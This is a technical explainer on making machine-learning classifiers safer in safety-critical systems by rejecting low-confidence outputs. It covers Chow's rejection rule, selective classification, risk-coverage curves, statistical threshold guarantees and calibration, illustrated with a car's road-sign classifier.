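# Partial rejection and partial checking of machine-learning outputs in safety-critical systems

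## Why a safety-critical system may refuse a model's output

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment, such as a car's brakes, railway signalling or an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers now put machine-learning models inside such systems, and these models are sometimes wrong. Suppose a car has a forward camera and a classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list of road signs, and the classifier labels 99% of signs correctly. On a drive past 300 signs, it would get about three wrong, and the labels alone would not show which three. In *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) ask what to do with the remaining 1% and which of the possible inputs fall into it.

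Better training can shrink that 1%. Alternatively, the system around the model can refuse some of its outputs, or check some of their properties before acting on them, without changing the model. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same road-sign case. When the classifier's answer looks uncertain, the car can consult GPS data or alert the driver to take control.

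### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the standard terms that engineers in dependable computing use to describe how things go wrong. A *failure* is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

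In the car, the fault might be a boundary that the classifier learned in training and that puts a 30 km/h sign under wet snow on the "80" side. The fault has no effect until winter, when the camera delivers such an image. The network then computes a high score for "80" (the error), and the classifier passes "80" to the speed controller (the classifier's failure). A component's failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it, so the controller now holds a wrong target speed, and the car fails when it accelerates past a school. Fault tolerance means breaking this chain by detecting errors and recovering from them before a component's failure makes the whole system fail. Refusing the classifier's output breaks the chain between the classifier and the controller.

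### What a classifier outputs, and why its errors are not ordinary bugs

A typical neural-network classifier computes one raw number per class for each image. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers read as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number often serves as the confidence score, which is meant to show how likely the output is to be right. Khokhar and colleagues give the example of a network-traffic classifier that assigns 0.91 to "normal" and 0.09 to "attack", so the label is "normal" and the confidence score is 0.91.

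A classifier's scores must add up to one across its listed classes, so even an image that belongs to none of them, such as a pizza advertisement, gets a label. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) calls classifiers "best-effort" components because they are designed to always give an answer.

When a conventional program gives a wrong output, the cause is usually a defect that a programmer introduced and can correct, such as a wrong condition. Myllyaho and colleagues call systems that use trained models inherently faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", because a model can be wrong even when its code has no defects.

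The reason lies in what training optimises. Given m examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, training looks for a function h that makes the average loss small:

R(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L measures how far the output h(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point to several things that a small average leaves open. The examples may come from different conditions than those the system will meet, and nobody may know how different. Even when they come from the right conditions, rare situations may be missing from them altogether, and there the behaviour of h depends on the mathematical form of the model and hardly at all on evidence. Then there is plain luck. A deployed system meets a finite number of cases, and its losses on those can be much larger than the expected loss. More data helps with the first two, but it does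 not yield a demonstration that no wrong answers remain. Zoppi and colleagues consider a classifier that never errs unrealistic to assess, given the size of the input space and the unpredictable behaviour near decision boundaries.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

If some errors will always remain, their form matters. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues calls it a *content failure* when a component delivers wrong information, and silence when it delivers nothing. It also distinguishes failures with a warning signal from those without one. Writers on classifiers use the term *omission failure* for a missing answer, whether the component stays silent or reports that it has rejected its output. (The 2004 taxonomy uses "omission" for a human's failure to act.) Reading the snow-covered sign as "80" is a content failure without a warning, while reporting "No reliable reading" would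 be an omission failure.

An omission is often easier to handle than a wrong answer because the receiving component can detect it without having the right answer. The speed controller can detect a missing reading with only a clock or a flag, but to detect that "80" is wrong, it would need the sign's actual value, 30, and then it would not need the classifier. Designers can also prepare one response to a missing answer in advance, whereas a wrong answer could be any of the incorrect labels. The prepared response is the *fallback*, and in many systems it leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which no unacceptable harm can follow.

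Rejecting a model's output works especially well in railway systems, where components exchange messages in regular cycles and the system treats a component as malfunctioning if it sends nothing for many cycles in a row. Khokhar and colleagues argue that a classifier able to reject its own outputs fits this scheme, because repeated rejections lead to a safe state in which the component is stopped. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so its designers must find a way for it to continue without the rejected output. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a "reject option", in which the model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a human operator usually examines the case instead. This is fast enough for a loan application, but on a scale of milliseconds, they write, only something like a train's dead man's switch will work, which halts operation in a reasonable manner.

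Any practical way of catching wrong answers will also reject some right ones. Suppose that out of 10,000 signs the classifier gets 100 wrong, and that a rejection mechanism removes 80 of these along with 300 correct labels. The car now acts on 20 wrong labels instead of 100, but it also has 300 fewer correct labels and must manage without an answer 380 times. Zoppi and colleagues note that such a mechanism never raises the classifier's accuracy and only turns wrong answers into missing ones. Whether this makes the car safer depends on what it does in those 380 cases. If rejecting a pedestrian detector's output triggers emergency braking, for example, each false rejection makes the car brake hard with traffic behind it.

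### Redundancy, identical and diverse

The older remedy for an unreliable component is to install more than one. *Homogeneous redundancy* uses identical copies. It works well against worn or damaged hardware, assuming that physical parts fail independently, but it does not protect against a design fault that recurs every time, because every copy has it. For such faults, Avižienis and colleagues require design diversity, which means separate designs that implement the same function. *Heterogeneous redundancy* is the broader idea of using different methods to do the same job, or part of it, so that they do not fail together.

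If a sign classifier mislabels an image, an identical copy will normally return the same wrong label. Myllyaho and colleagues could see no benefit in having identical copies vote, so they dropped that option from the list of fault-tolerance designs they drew up to discuss with practitioners. A designer can train a second, different model instead, but two models that learn from similar data by similar methods may well mislabel the same images, so the designer has to show that their errors are independent.

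### Serban's argument

In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* (2019), the software engineer Alexandru Serban proposes treating the total uncertainty that machine-learning components bring into a system as a problem of software architecture. He calls this "inherent uncertainty", doubts that improving the components can remove it, and suggests that designers contain it with architectural patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems.

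Serban lists nine safety challenges. Five concern what engineers can establish before a system goes into service. Deep networks are complex and opaque, and an explanation constructed afterwards is not the rule the network applies. Tests cover only a small part of the input space. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, is either impossible or limited to small models. There is little hand-written code to review. Mistakes in the requirements are hard to trace because few design decisions are explicit. The other four challenges arise in operation. Performance is sensitive even to small differences between training data and real inputs. The output is a probability distribution over a possibly enormous set of outcomes, which in his view makes range checks impossible. Where one network learns the whole path from sensor to actuator, fault detection can only check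 that the system is still online. Heterogeneous redundancy is limited because only neural networks are accurate enough for a task like object recognition, and they share their weaknesses.

Some of Serban's objections are too strong. A range check is easy when the output is a physical quantity. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software keeps speed and steering angle below fixed limits whatever the learned controller outputs. Serban also recommends sanity checks and "small forms of heterogeneous redundancy", which would make no sense if he ruled out all checks and second opinions. The consistent reading is that he rules out only *complete* ones. His objections don't apply to a check that covers some properties of an output, or to a second instrument that does a small part of the job.

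From the challenges he derives three directions for new patterns, which differ in how much of the burden of safety the model carries.

*Delegation of safety responsibility* moves that responsibility entirely from the model to a separate executor with its own sensors. If a learned planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre, the executor delays it or picks another path. The model then needs only simple safeguards, such as a watchdog (a timer that detects when a program has stopped responding) or identical copies. The executor becomes more complex because it has to contain the safety reasoning.

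*Partial rejection of safety responsibility* leaves the model partly responsible for safety. The system can reject a prediction if its confidence score is too low, or postpone a decision until the confidence is high enough. It can also verify some property of the output independently, for example by using a drone's altimeter to rule out a reported bird at high altitude. Serban adds that simpler, formally verifiable algorithms could check some properties of a more complex one. He expects such measures to reduce the demands on testing but doesn't measure the effect.

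*Full acceptance of safety responsibility* is for systems that can tolerate no uncertainty, such as the planner of a spacecraft so far from Earth that messages take a very long time to arrive. The designer chooses a weaker algorithm whose safety properties can be verified over a more powerful model. Serban thought this was almost impossible for complicated tasks at the time.

### Two meanings of rejection, and no finished pattern

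Serban's heading refers to rejecting *safety responsibility*, but the paragraphs under it are about rejecting *predictions*. A system rejects a prediction at run time, for example by discarding the label a model has given an image. Responsibility is assigned at design time, when designers decide which component the safety of the whole system will depend on. The two are connected, since a designer who knows that the system can discard doubtful outputs may reasonably require less of the model.

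Rejecting some of a model's outputs does not necessarily reduce the model's responsibility. If a system rejects a tenth of the outputs and acts on the rest without further checks, the model has as much responsibility as before for the outputs the system accepts. If the system has no adequate fallback for the outputs it rejects, nothing takes over the model's responsibility for them. Partial rejection is therefore best understood as the run-time act of refusing some outputs and relying on the rest. This act is meant to reduce the model's responsibility, but the designer has to show separately that it does.

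The proposal has a larger gap. Serban acknowledges in his conclusion that "no pattern is yet presented", and the 2019 paper is a research agenda. He writes only that patterns for partial rejection could resemble sanity checks, partial fault detection or "partial n-self checking programming", citing a catalogue of safety patterns by Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013), *Building a safety architecture pattern system*.

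His next publication on the subject, *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), offers a way to compare architectures during design. The method annotates each learned component with its sources of uncertainty and uses a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, to compute how that uncertainty spreads. The paper's example is the perception system of a self-driving car. When depth estimation faced heavy noise from the environment, the probability of uncertain planning was about 10% lower with three separate networks than with one jointly trained network. The ranking reversed when the probability that such noise would make the depth estimate itself uncertain rose above roughly 0.7. The method can help a designer choose between two layouts, but it still does not specify when to reject an output or what to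 do next.

In five interviews with experienced software architects, a small sample, Myllyaho and colleagues found some fault-tolerance patterns in use around learned models but no established framework for choosing among them. Detailed designs have since appeared, many from a group at the University of Florence. Khokhar and colleagues describe and test nine architectures for classifiers that can reject their outputs, none of them called "partial N-self-checking". *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi, Cennini and colleagues, 2026) continues that work.

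The term "partial N-self-checking programming" has no settled definition. In classical N-self-checking programming, several components do the same job, each checks its own result, and a spare takes over when the active one fails its check. Serban does not explain what the partial version leaves out. "Partial" could mean that each check covers only some properties of the result, so a component can pass its own check and still be wrong. It could also mean that only some of the components have a check, or that the spare can do only part of the job. These designs have different weaknesses, so anyone assessing the idea has to choose one and say which.

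## Rejecting outputs below a confidence threshold

A threshold on the confidence score is the easiest to build of the measures that Serban grouped under partial rejection. The system uses an output if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise switches to a fallback. The comparison takes one line of code, but choosing the threshold is harder. The theory for choosing it dates from the 1950s, when engineers wanted machines to read printed characters.

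### Chow's rule

Worn type and electrical noise garble some characters that reach a reading machine. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the choice between naming a character and rejecting it as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a loss to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the decisions that minimize the expected loss.

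Highleyman (1962) considered a simple version of these costs, in which every misreading costs the same, every rejection costs less than a misreading, and correct answers cost nothing. Set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and call the cost of a rejection d. Suppose that for a given input the top class has probability p of being the right one. Then

expected cost of accepting = p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p

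expected cost of rejecting = d

Chow's rule is to accept an output only when p ≥ 1 − d, because the expected loss from accepting, 1 − p, is then no greater than the loss from rejecting, d. The decision about one input does not affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimizes the average loss.

With d = 0.1, a wrong answer is as bad as ten rejections and the threshold is 0.9. With d = 0.001, it is as bad as a thousand rejections and the threshold is 0.999. Suppose the sign classifier returns "80" with a 0.95 probability of being right. Accepting the label has an expected loss of 0.05, so the car should accept it at d = 0.1 and reject it at d = 0.001.

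Chow's rule can also be applied in reverse, because any threshold implies how many times worse a wrong answer is than a rejection. Khokhar and colleagues imagine three versions of their network-traffic classifier, with thresholds of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.7. Only the first rejects the output that scored 0.91. Under Chow's rule, these thresholds imply that a wrong answer is as bad as 100, 10 and about 3 rejections, respectively. For their experiments, they chose 0.8 after looking at the results, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. That threshold implies that a wrong answer is as bad as five rejections, which would be a strangely low ratio for a system that could misread a speed limit of 30 as 80 outside a school.

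Errors can differ in severity. Suppose that reading a 30 sign as "80" has a loss of 1, reading an 80 sign as "30" has a loss of 0.1 because the car only drives too slowly, and rejecting an output has a loss of 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.95 for 80 and 0.05 for 30, accepting "80" has an expected loss of 0.05 · 1 = 0.05. This is more than 0.02, so the car should reject the output. If the probabilities are reversed, accepting "30" has an expected loss of 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005, so the car should accept it. The confidence score is 0.95 in both cases, so a single threshold cannot produce both decisions, but a separate threshold for each class can.

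All of this assumes that p is the true probability, which nobody can observe. Designers use the model's own score instead, and that score is often too high. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule for the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. The best rule then rejects an input when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a limit that varies from input to input. Applying this rule exactly would require knowing how wrong the model's probabilities are for each input.

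The rule does not need the exact value of p, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This makes it possible to train a rejection rule without estimating probabilities.

### Counting accepted and rejected outputs

To judge a threshold, a designer has to count what it does to correct and wrong outputs. Take a weaker sign classifier than before, one that mislabels 5% of signs. A threshold removes 4 of these 5 percentage points, and it also rejects correct labels on another 6% of signs. Khokhar and colleagues arrange such figures as follows:

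| | Correct output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 89% (α_w) | 1% (ε_w) | 90% |
| Rejected | 6% (φ_c) | 4% (φ_m) | 10% (φ) |
| Total | 95% (α) | 5% (ε) | 100% |

The original accuracy α splits into accepted and rejected correct outputs, and the original error ε splits into accepted and rejected wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 90%, the residual error ε_w is 1%, and false rejections φ_c make up 6% of all inputs. Khokhar and colleagues derive two ratios from the table:

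drop in errors = φ_m / ε = 4 / 5 = 80%

share of rejections that were deserved = φ_m / φ = 4 / 10 = 40%

They advise designers to aim mainly for a large drop in errors while keeping the share of rejections that are correct high enough. Neither measure is useful alone, because a system that rejects everything cuts errors by 100%, and a system that correctly rejects a single output a year has 100% correct rejections.

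They do not specify what "high enough" is, but it follows from Chow's costs. In the example, the average cost per sign is 0.05 without a threshold. With one, it is 0.01 for the remaining errors plus 0.10 · d for the rejections, or 0.02 at d = 0.1. In general, the threshold reduces the cost of errors by φ_m and adds a rejection cost of d · φ, so it is worth having only if the share of rejections that are deserved, φ_m / φ, is larger than d. Here, that share is 40%, far above the 10% required.

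A threshold that is worthwhile for one classifier can stop being worthwhile for a better one. Suppose a new model is wrong on only 0.5% of signs, and the threshold still catches 80% of its errors and rejects the same fraction of its correct labels. Deserved rejections fall to 0.4% of signs while false ones rise slightly to about 6.3%, so the deserved share of rejections falls to about 6%. At d = 0.1, accepting every label would now be better than using the threshold. At d = 0.001, the threshold remains clearly worthwhile. A designer who replaces the model therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new model is better in every respect.

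The comparison with d can also show when to stop raising a threshold. The share to compare with d is the share of errors among the outputs just above the threshold, which the next small increase would reject. As long as that share is greater than d, rejecting those outputs does less harm than accepting them. At d = 0.001, the designer in the example should keep raising the threshold well beyond the point where the deserved share is 40%, because even a group with one error in 500 is worth rejecting.

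### Two error rates for the same threshold

In the example, the car acts on a wrong label for 1% of all signs. Out of the labels it acts on, however, 1 / 90 or about 1.1% are wrong. The 1% is the residual error. The literature on selective classification, as researchers call classification with a reject option, mostly uses the other figure and calls it the *selective risk* or *selective error*. The two are related by

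selective error = residual error / acceptance rate

The gap is small at an acceptance rate of 90%, but it widens as the system rejects more. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested a threshold on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At the strictest setting, their ResNet-50 network accepted 26% of the test images and was wrong on 1.64% of those. The residual error was therefore about 0.4% of all test images, so the same result could appear as "1.6% error" in one report and "0.4% error" in another.

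A safety target of "at most 1% wrong" is therefore ambiguous. The example system meets it if the 1% is a share of all signs, but not if it is a share of accepted labels. The right reading depends on how the rest of the safety analysis uses the number. Khokhar and colleagues note that engineers must show that a critical component's probability of failure on demand is below a set limit. A demand is any occasion when the system calls on the component, whether or not it gets an answer, so the rate of dangerous wrong answers per demand corresponds to the residual error. A later component that sets how much weight to give an "80" it has just received needs the selective error instead, because that label has already passed the threshold.

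A classifier can meet a limit on residual error by rejecting almost every input, since a system that accepts nothing has a residual error of zero. The target therefore also needs a minimum acceptance rate or a separate limit on rejections.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives one acceptance rate and one selective error. The *risk-coverage curve* plots the selective error against the acceptance rate for all thresholds ("coverage" is the usual name for the acceptance rate). At the right-hand end, where the system accepts everything, the selective error equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. For the sign classifier, the selective error is 5% there and 1.1% at an acceptance rate of 90%.

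The curve normally falls towards the left, as the system rejects more, but *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that it does not always do so. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 signs get a wrong label with a score near 1. At one threshold, the system might accept 9,000 signs with 45 errors, a selective error of 0.5%. If a higher threshold accepts only 1,000 signs and those 10 errors are still among them, the selective error doubles to 1%. The residual error cannot rise in this way, because a higher threshold only removes outputs from the accepted set. In this example, the number of accepted errors falls from 45 to 10.

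Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. This is convenient for ranking scores in a benchmark, but it averages over acceptance rates that a given system will never use. A safety argument depends on the part of the curve near the intended threshold. For example, a score that is better only at 40% acceptance does not help a car that needs an answer for at least 90% of signs.

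The curve is also useful to designers who cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an automated driving system that disengages and hands over to the driver. Few people could say how many such handovers are as bad as one wrong decision. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two formulations that don't require this comparison. A designer can cap the selective error and maximise the acceptance rate, or set a minimum acceptance rate and minimise the selective error. Chow used a version of the second in 1957, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

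*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that these formulations, which set a fixed penalty for each rejection, a limit on the error or a limit on the acceptance rate, all have an optimal solution of the same form. The system makes the best available prediction, accepts inputs whose expected error is below a threshold, and rejects those above it. Inputs exactly on the threshold may need a random decision. If the system may reject at most 10% of inputs, 8% have an expected error above 0.3 and another 5% have an expected error of exactly 0.3, the optimal rule rejects two fifths of the tied inputs at random. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves the corresponding result for two classes, even when such ties occur. In a safety-critical system, a designer would probably reject all or none of the tied inputs and lose a little performance, since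 a component that behaves randomly is harder to test.

### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold read off a curve may meet the target only by luck, because the curve comes from a finite set of labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure in 2017 that accounts for this. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target r* for the selective error, and the small probability δ of missing that target that the designer will accept. It also needs m labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier, now usually called calibration data.

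The procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the example in the middle as a trial threshold.
3. Count how many examples this threshold accepts and how many of those the classifier gets wrong.
4. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective error from these two counts.
5. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold in order to accept more. If it is not, try a higher one.
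6. Keep halving the remaining range, for about log₂ m rounds, and return the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If the threshold accepts n examples and e of them are wrong, b is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would have had only a small probability of occurring:

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n, and k is the number of rounds. The division by k is there because each round is another opportunity to be misled by luck.

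For the sign classifier, with 10,000 calibration signs and δ = 0.001, the search takes 14 rounds and finds a threshold that accepts 9,000 signs, of which 100 are wrong. The observed selective error is 1.1%, but the designer can claim only the bound of about 1.6%. There is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unrepresentative calibration set has made that claim false. The reasoning is easiest to defend if the trial thresholds do not depend on earlier results, but in this search they do. A cautious designer can instead list 100 thresholds before looking at any labels and replace δ / k with δ / 100, which raises the bound only to about 1.7%.

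Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, using about 5,000 calibration images for the two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 25,000 for ImageNet. On separate test images, the selective error stayed below the bound in every case they reported. How much the classifiers could still accept varied widely:

| Images and network | Acceptance rate at a 2% target | Acceptance rate at a 5% target |
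|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), VGG-16 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), VGG-16 | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), VGG-16 | 23.2% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 48.8% |

So the guarantee held even where the classifier was weak, but more outputs were rejected there. These networks are old, and newer ones would accept more outputs at the same target. Still, a poor model made safe with a threshold may be of little use to the car if, for example, it reads signs only a quarter of the time. The procedure is also not guaranteed to reach the target. If the score ranks the outputs badly, the bound that the procedure returns can be far from r*, so the designer has to check the bound.

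*Conformal risk control* is a more recent technique with a simpler calculation. In its application to thresholds, it limits the residual error. Let n be the number of calibration examples, W the number of them that a threshold accepts and the classifier gets wrong, and α the limit on the residual error (not to be confused with the accuracy in the table above). The designer chooses the lowest threshold for which

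(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Someone who knew the labels of the n calibration signs and the next sign on the road could choose the lowest threshold at which accepted errors make up at most a share α of all n + 1 signs. If the signs arrive in no particular order, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its probability of being an accepted error is at most α. In practice the next sign's label is unknown, so the method counts it as an accepted error. This is the 1 added to W, which can raise the threshold but never lower it.

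With 10,000 calibration signs and a limit of 1%, the example threshold narrowly fails, because (100 + 1) / 10,001 is just over 1%. A slightly higher threshold with 99 accepted errors passes.

This guarantee is easier to meet than Geifman and El-Yaniv's partly because it is weaker. It limits the residual error only on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. An unlucky set could produce a threshold with a true residual error of 1.2%, and the method gives no probability for that. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds for all but a fraction δ of such sets. The simple formula also requires an error measure that never increases as the threshold rises. The residual error meets this requirement, but the selective error does not, as the ten high-scoring errors above showed, so a designer who needs to limit the selective error cannot just substitute it into the formula.

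Conformal risk control also applies to perception tasks in which an output can be partly right. For example, a network may give every pixel of a camera image a probability of belonging to a pedestrian, and the system treats a pixel as "pedestrian" if this probability is above a cut-off. The loss for each calibration image is the fraction of true pedestrian pixels that the system misses, which cannot rise when the cut-off falls. The designer replaces W with the sum of these losses and picks the highest cut-off that satisfies the inequality. This limits the average fraction of missed pixels but not false alarms, so a very low cut-off could mark large parts of the road as pedestrian.

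Both methods need an enormous amount of data to support the failure rates that some safety-critical functions require. For a limit of one in a million, conformal risk control needs at least 999,999 calibration examples, with no accepted error among them. With fewer examples, the inequality has no solution and the system must reject everything. For the binomial bound with no observed errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. At δ = 0.001 and b = one in a million, n is about 6.9 million accepted examples, all correctly labelled and correctly classified. Dividing δ by the number of rounds would increase n further.

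### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods assume that the inputs in deployment resemble the calibration data. Geifman and El-Yaniv require examples drawn independently from the distribution the classifier will face. Conformal risk control makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. If a car is calibrated on summer drives and then encounters snow, neither condition holds and the calculated limit may be far too low. Khokhar and colleagues consider the assumption valid only for a very small set of static, standalone systems.

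Deployment data can differ from training data in several ways, none of which necessarily lowers the confidence score. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list these in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The camera can develop defective pixels, or the weather and light can change. Familiar objects can look unfamiliar, such as a truck lying on its side or, for a detector trained in summer, a pedestrian in a winter coat. An object outside the network's classes can appear, such as a dog crossing the road. Somebody can also alter the scene deliberately, for example by painting black lines on the road that the network mistakes for lane markings.

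The assumption can also fail within the calibration data, where the failure is harder to notice. A video of 10,000 consecutive frames may show only 40 different signs, and the outputs for the same sign tend to be right or wrong together. The frames carry much less information than 10,000 independent signs would, so a bound that treats them as independent is too optimistic, and it is safer to count each sign once.

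Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average over all conditions. If 90% of driving is by day, with a residual error of 0.5%, and 10% is at night, with 5.5%, the overall figure is 1.0% and the system meets its target. Anyone who drives only at night faces 5.5 times that error rate. A designer can calibrate separately for day and night, but each group then needs enough labelled examples of its own, and someone has to identify the groups beforehand.

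Monitoring the acceptance rate can reveal a change in the inputs without requiring labels. If the threshold accepted 90% of calibration signs but accepts only 70% on the road, the inputs have changed. However, a rate of 90% on the road does not show that the inputs are the same, because they may include a new group that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

### Scores from the output and trained rejection rules

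The guarantees hold for any confidence score, even a useless one. With a poor score, though, fewer outputs are accepted, because the threshold has to reject many correct outputs to exclude the wrong ones. Only the ranking of outputs by score matters, so this method, unlike Chow's rule, doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities.

Khokhar and colleagues mention three scores that a designer can compute directly from a classifier's output: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so the system rejects an output when the entropy is too high. With two classes, all three scores rank outputs identically. With more classes they can disagree, as these two outputs of a five-class sign reader show:

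| Probabilities | Top probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.38, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

Two outputs can have the same top probability even though one has a single close rival and the other has its remaining probability spread over four classes. They are equally doubtful when scored by top probability, but the first is more doubtful when scored by the gap between the top two probabilities, and the second is more doubtful when scored by entropy. If all errors cost the same and the probabilities are correct, Chow's rule depends only on the top probability, and using either of the other scores means rejecting some outputs that are no more likely to be wrong than those accepted. Real probabilities are not correct, so the choice among the scores has to be made by testing.

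These scores need no retraining or access to the inside of the model, add almost no computing time, and let the designer change the threshold whenever the target changes. They can also perform as well as or better than methods that need more computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The results were nearly identical on the two CIFAR collections. On ImageNet, at an acceptance rate of 60%, the selective error was 10% with the top probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout.

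An output score is limited because it contains only what the classifier's last layer provides, which for some models is very little. In the experiments by Khokhar and colleagues, the 0.8 threshold rejected almost none of a decision tree's outputs. Ferreira and colleagues report that softmax-based methods for neural networks show promise at recognising unusual inputs but seem to do worse at detecting the model's actual errors, which the threshold is meant to catch.

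The alternative is to train the rejection rule together with the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv expected in 2017 that the best performance would require this, and left it as an open problem. They later proposed SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time. Training of this kind can, for example, minimise

selective error + λ · (shortfall in acceptance)²

where the shortfall is the amount by which the acceptance rate falls below a chosen minimum, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without the second term, the network could reduce its error by rejecting nearly everything. With it, the network can concentrate on the inputs it will accept and stop trying to fit the hopeless ones, which no threshold on a finished classifier can achieve.

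A designer can also build the rejection cost d into the training instead of estimating probabilities, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* suggests. For each class, a component learns only whether the probability of that class is above 1 − d. For d = 0.1, the training penalises a wrong "yes" nine times as heavily as a wrong "no". The drawback is that the safety team has to retrain the model if it later changes d, for example to 0.001, whereas a team that uses an output score only moves the threshold.

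Ferreira and colleagues consider retraining the main drawback of joint training in general, because any change to the rejection rule means training the complete model again. The method also fits poorly with the common practice of starting from an openly available model, and it requires expertise that is hard to find. They also argue for keeping the rejection rule separate, because safety engineers can then develop it independently of the people who built the classifier, and the two groups are less likely to share the same blind spots. However, joint training can improve performance on a specific task.

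Ferreira and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found the results too contradictory to rank detection methods definitively. It is clearer which method to try first. A designer can measure the risk-coverage curve of the top probability in an afternoon, using labelled data that the project needs anyway. A jointly trained rule has to beat that curve near the intended acceptance rate by enough to justify the retraining. It also needs fresh calibration data after every change, because the guarantee for the old threshold does not apply to the new model.

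## When the confidence score is wrong

A threshold removes errors only if wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than correct ones. A score that is an accurate probability on average can fail to meet this condition, and one that is far too high throughout can still meet it.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 90% of all outputs with a score of 0.9 are right:

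P(output is correct | score = s) = s, for every value of s

A score *ranks* well if wrong outputs score lower than correct ones. A common measure of ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a score that carries no information about errors.

Suppose a classifier reads 90 of 100 signs correctly, and compare two possible scores:

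| | Score on the 90 correct outputs | Score on the 10 wrong outputs | Calibrated | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.97 | no | 1 |

If a model produces 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, a score of 0.90 for every output (score A) is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, because any threshold accepts either all the outputs or none. Score B is badly calibrated, because outputs that score 0.97 are always wrong, but a threshold of 0.98 rejects all ten errors and no correct output.

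With a rejection penalty of 0.1, Chow's rule would accept every output with score B, including the wrong ones. A designer who instead counted errors on labelled examples would find the better threshold.

Neural networks often give scores that are too high, a problem called *overconfidence*. A standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw numbers by a constant T before the softmax. The designer picks the T that best fits labelled data, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that such repairs do little for rejection. If rescaling keeps all scores in the same order, the system accepts the same outputs as before at any given acceptance rate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the stronger claim that this kind of calibration leaves the ranking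 error unchanged.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep outputs in the same order of confidence only when there are two classes. The two five-class outputs compared in the previous section both had a top probability of 0.60. With T = 2, it falls to 0.51 for the output with one close rival and to 0.38 for the output with four weak rivals. Temperature scaling can therefore reorder outputs a little. Rabanser and Papernot report that earlier studies disagreed about whether it helps, and this reordering may be part of the reason.

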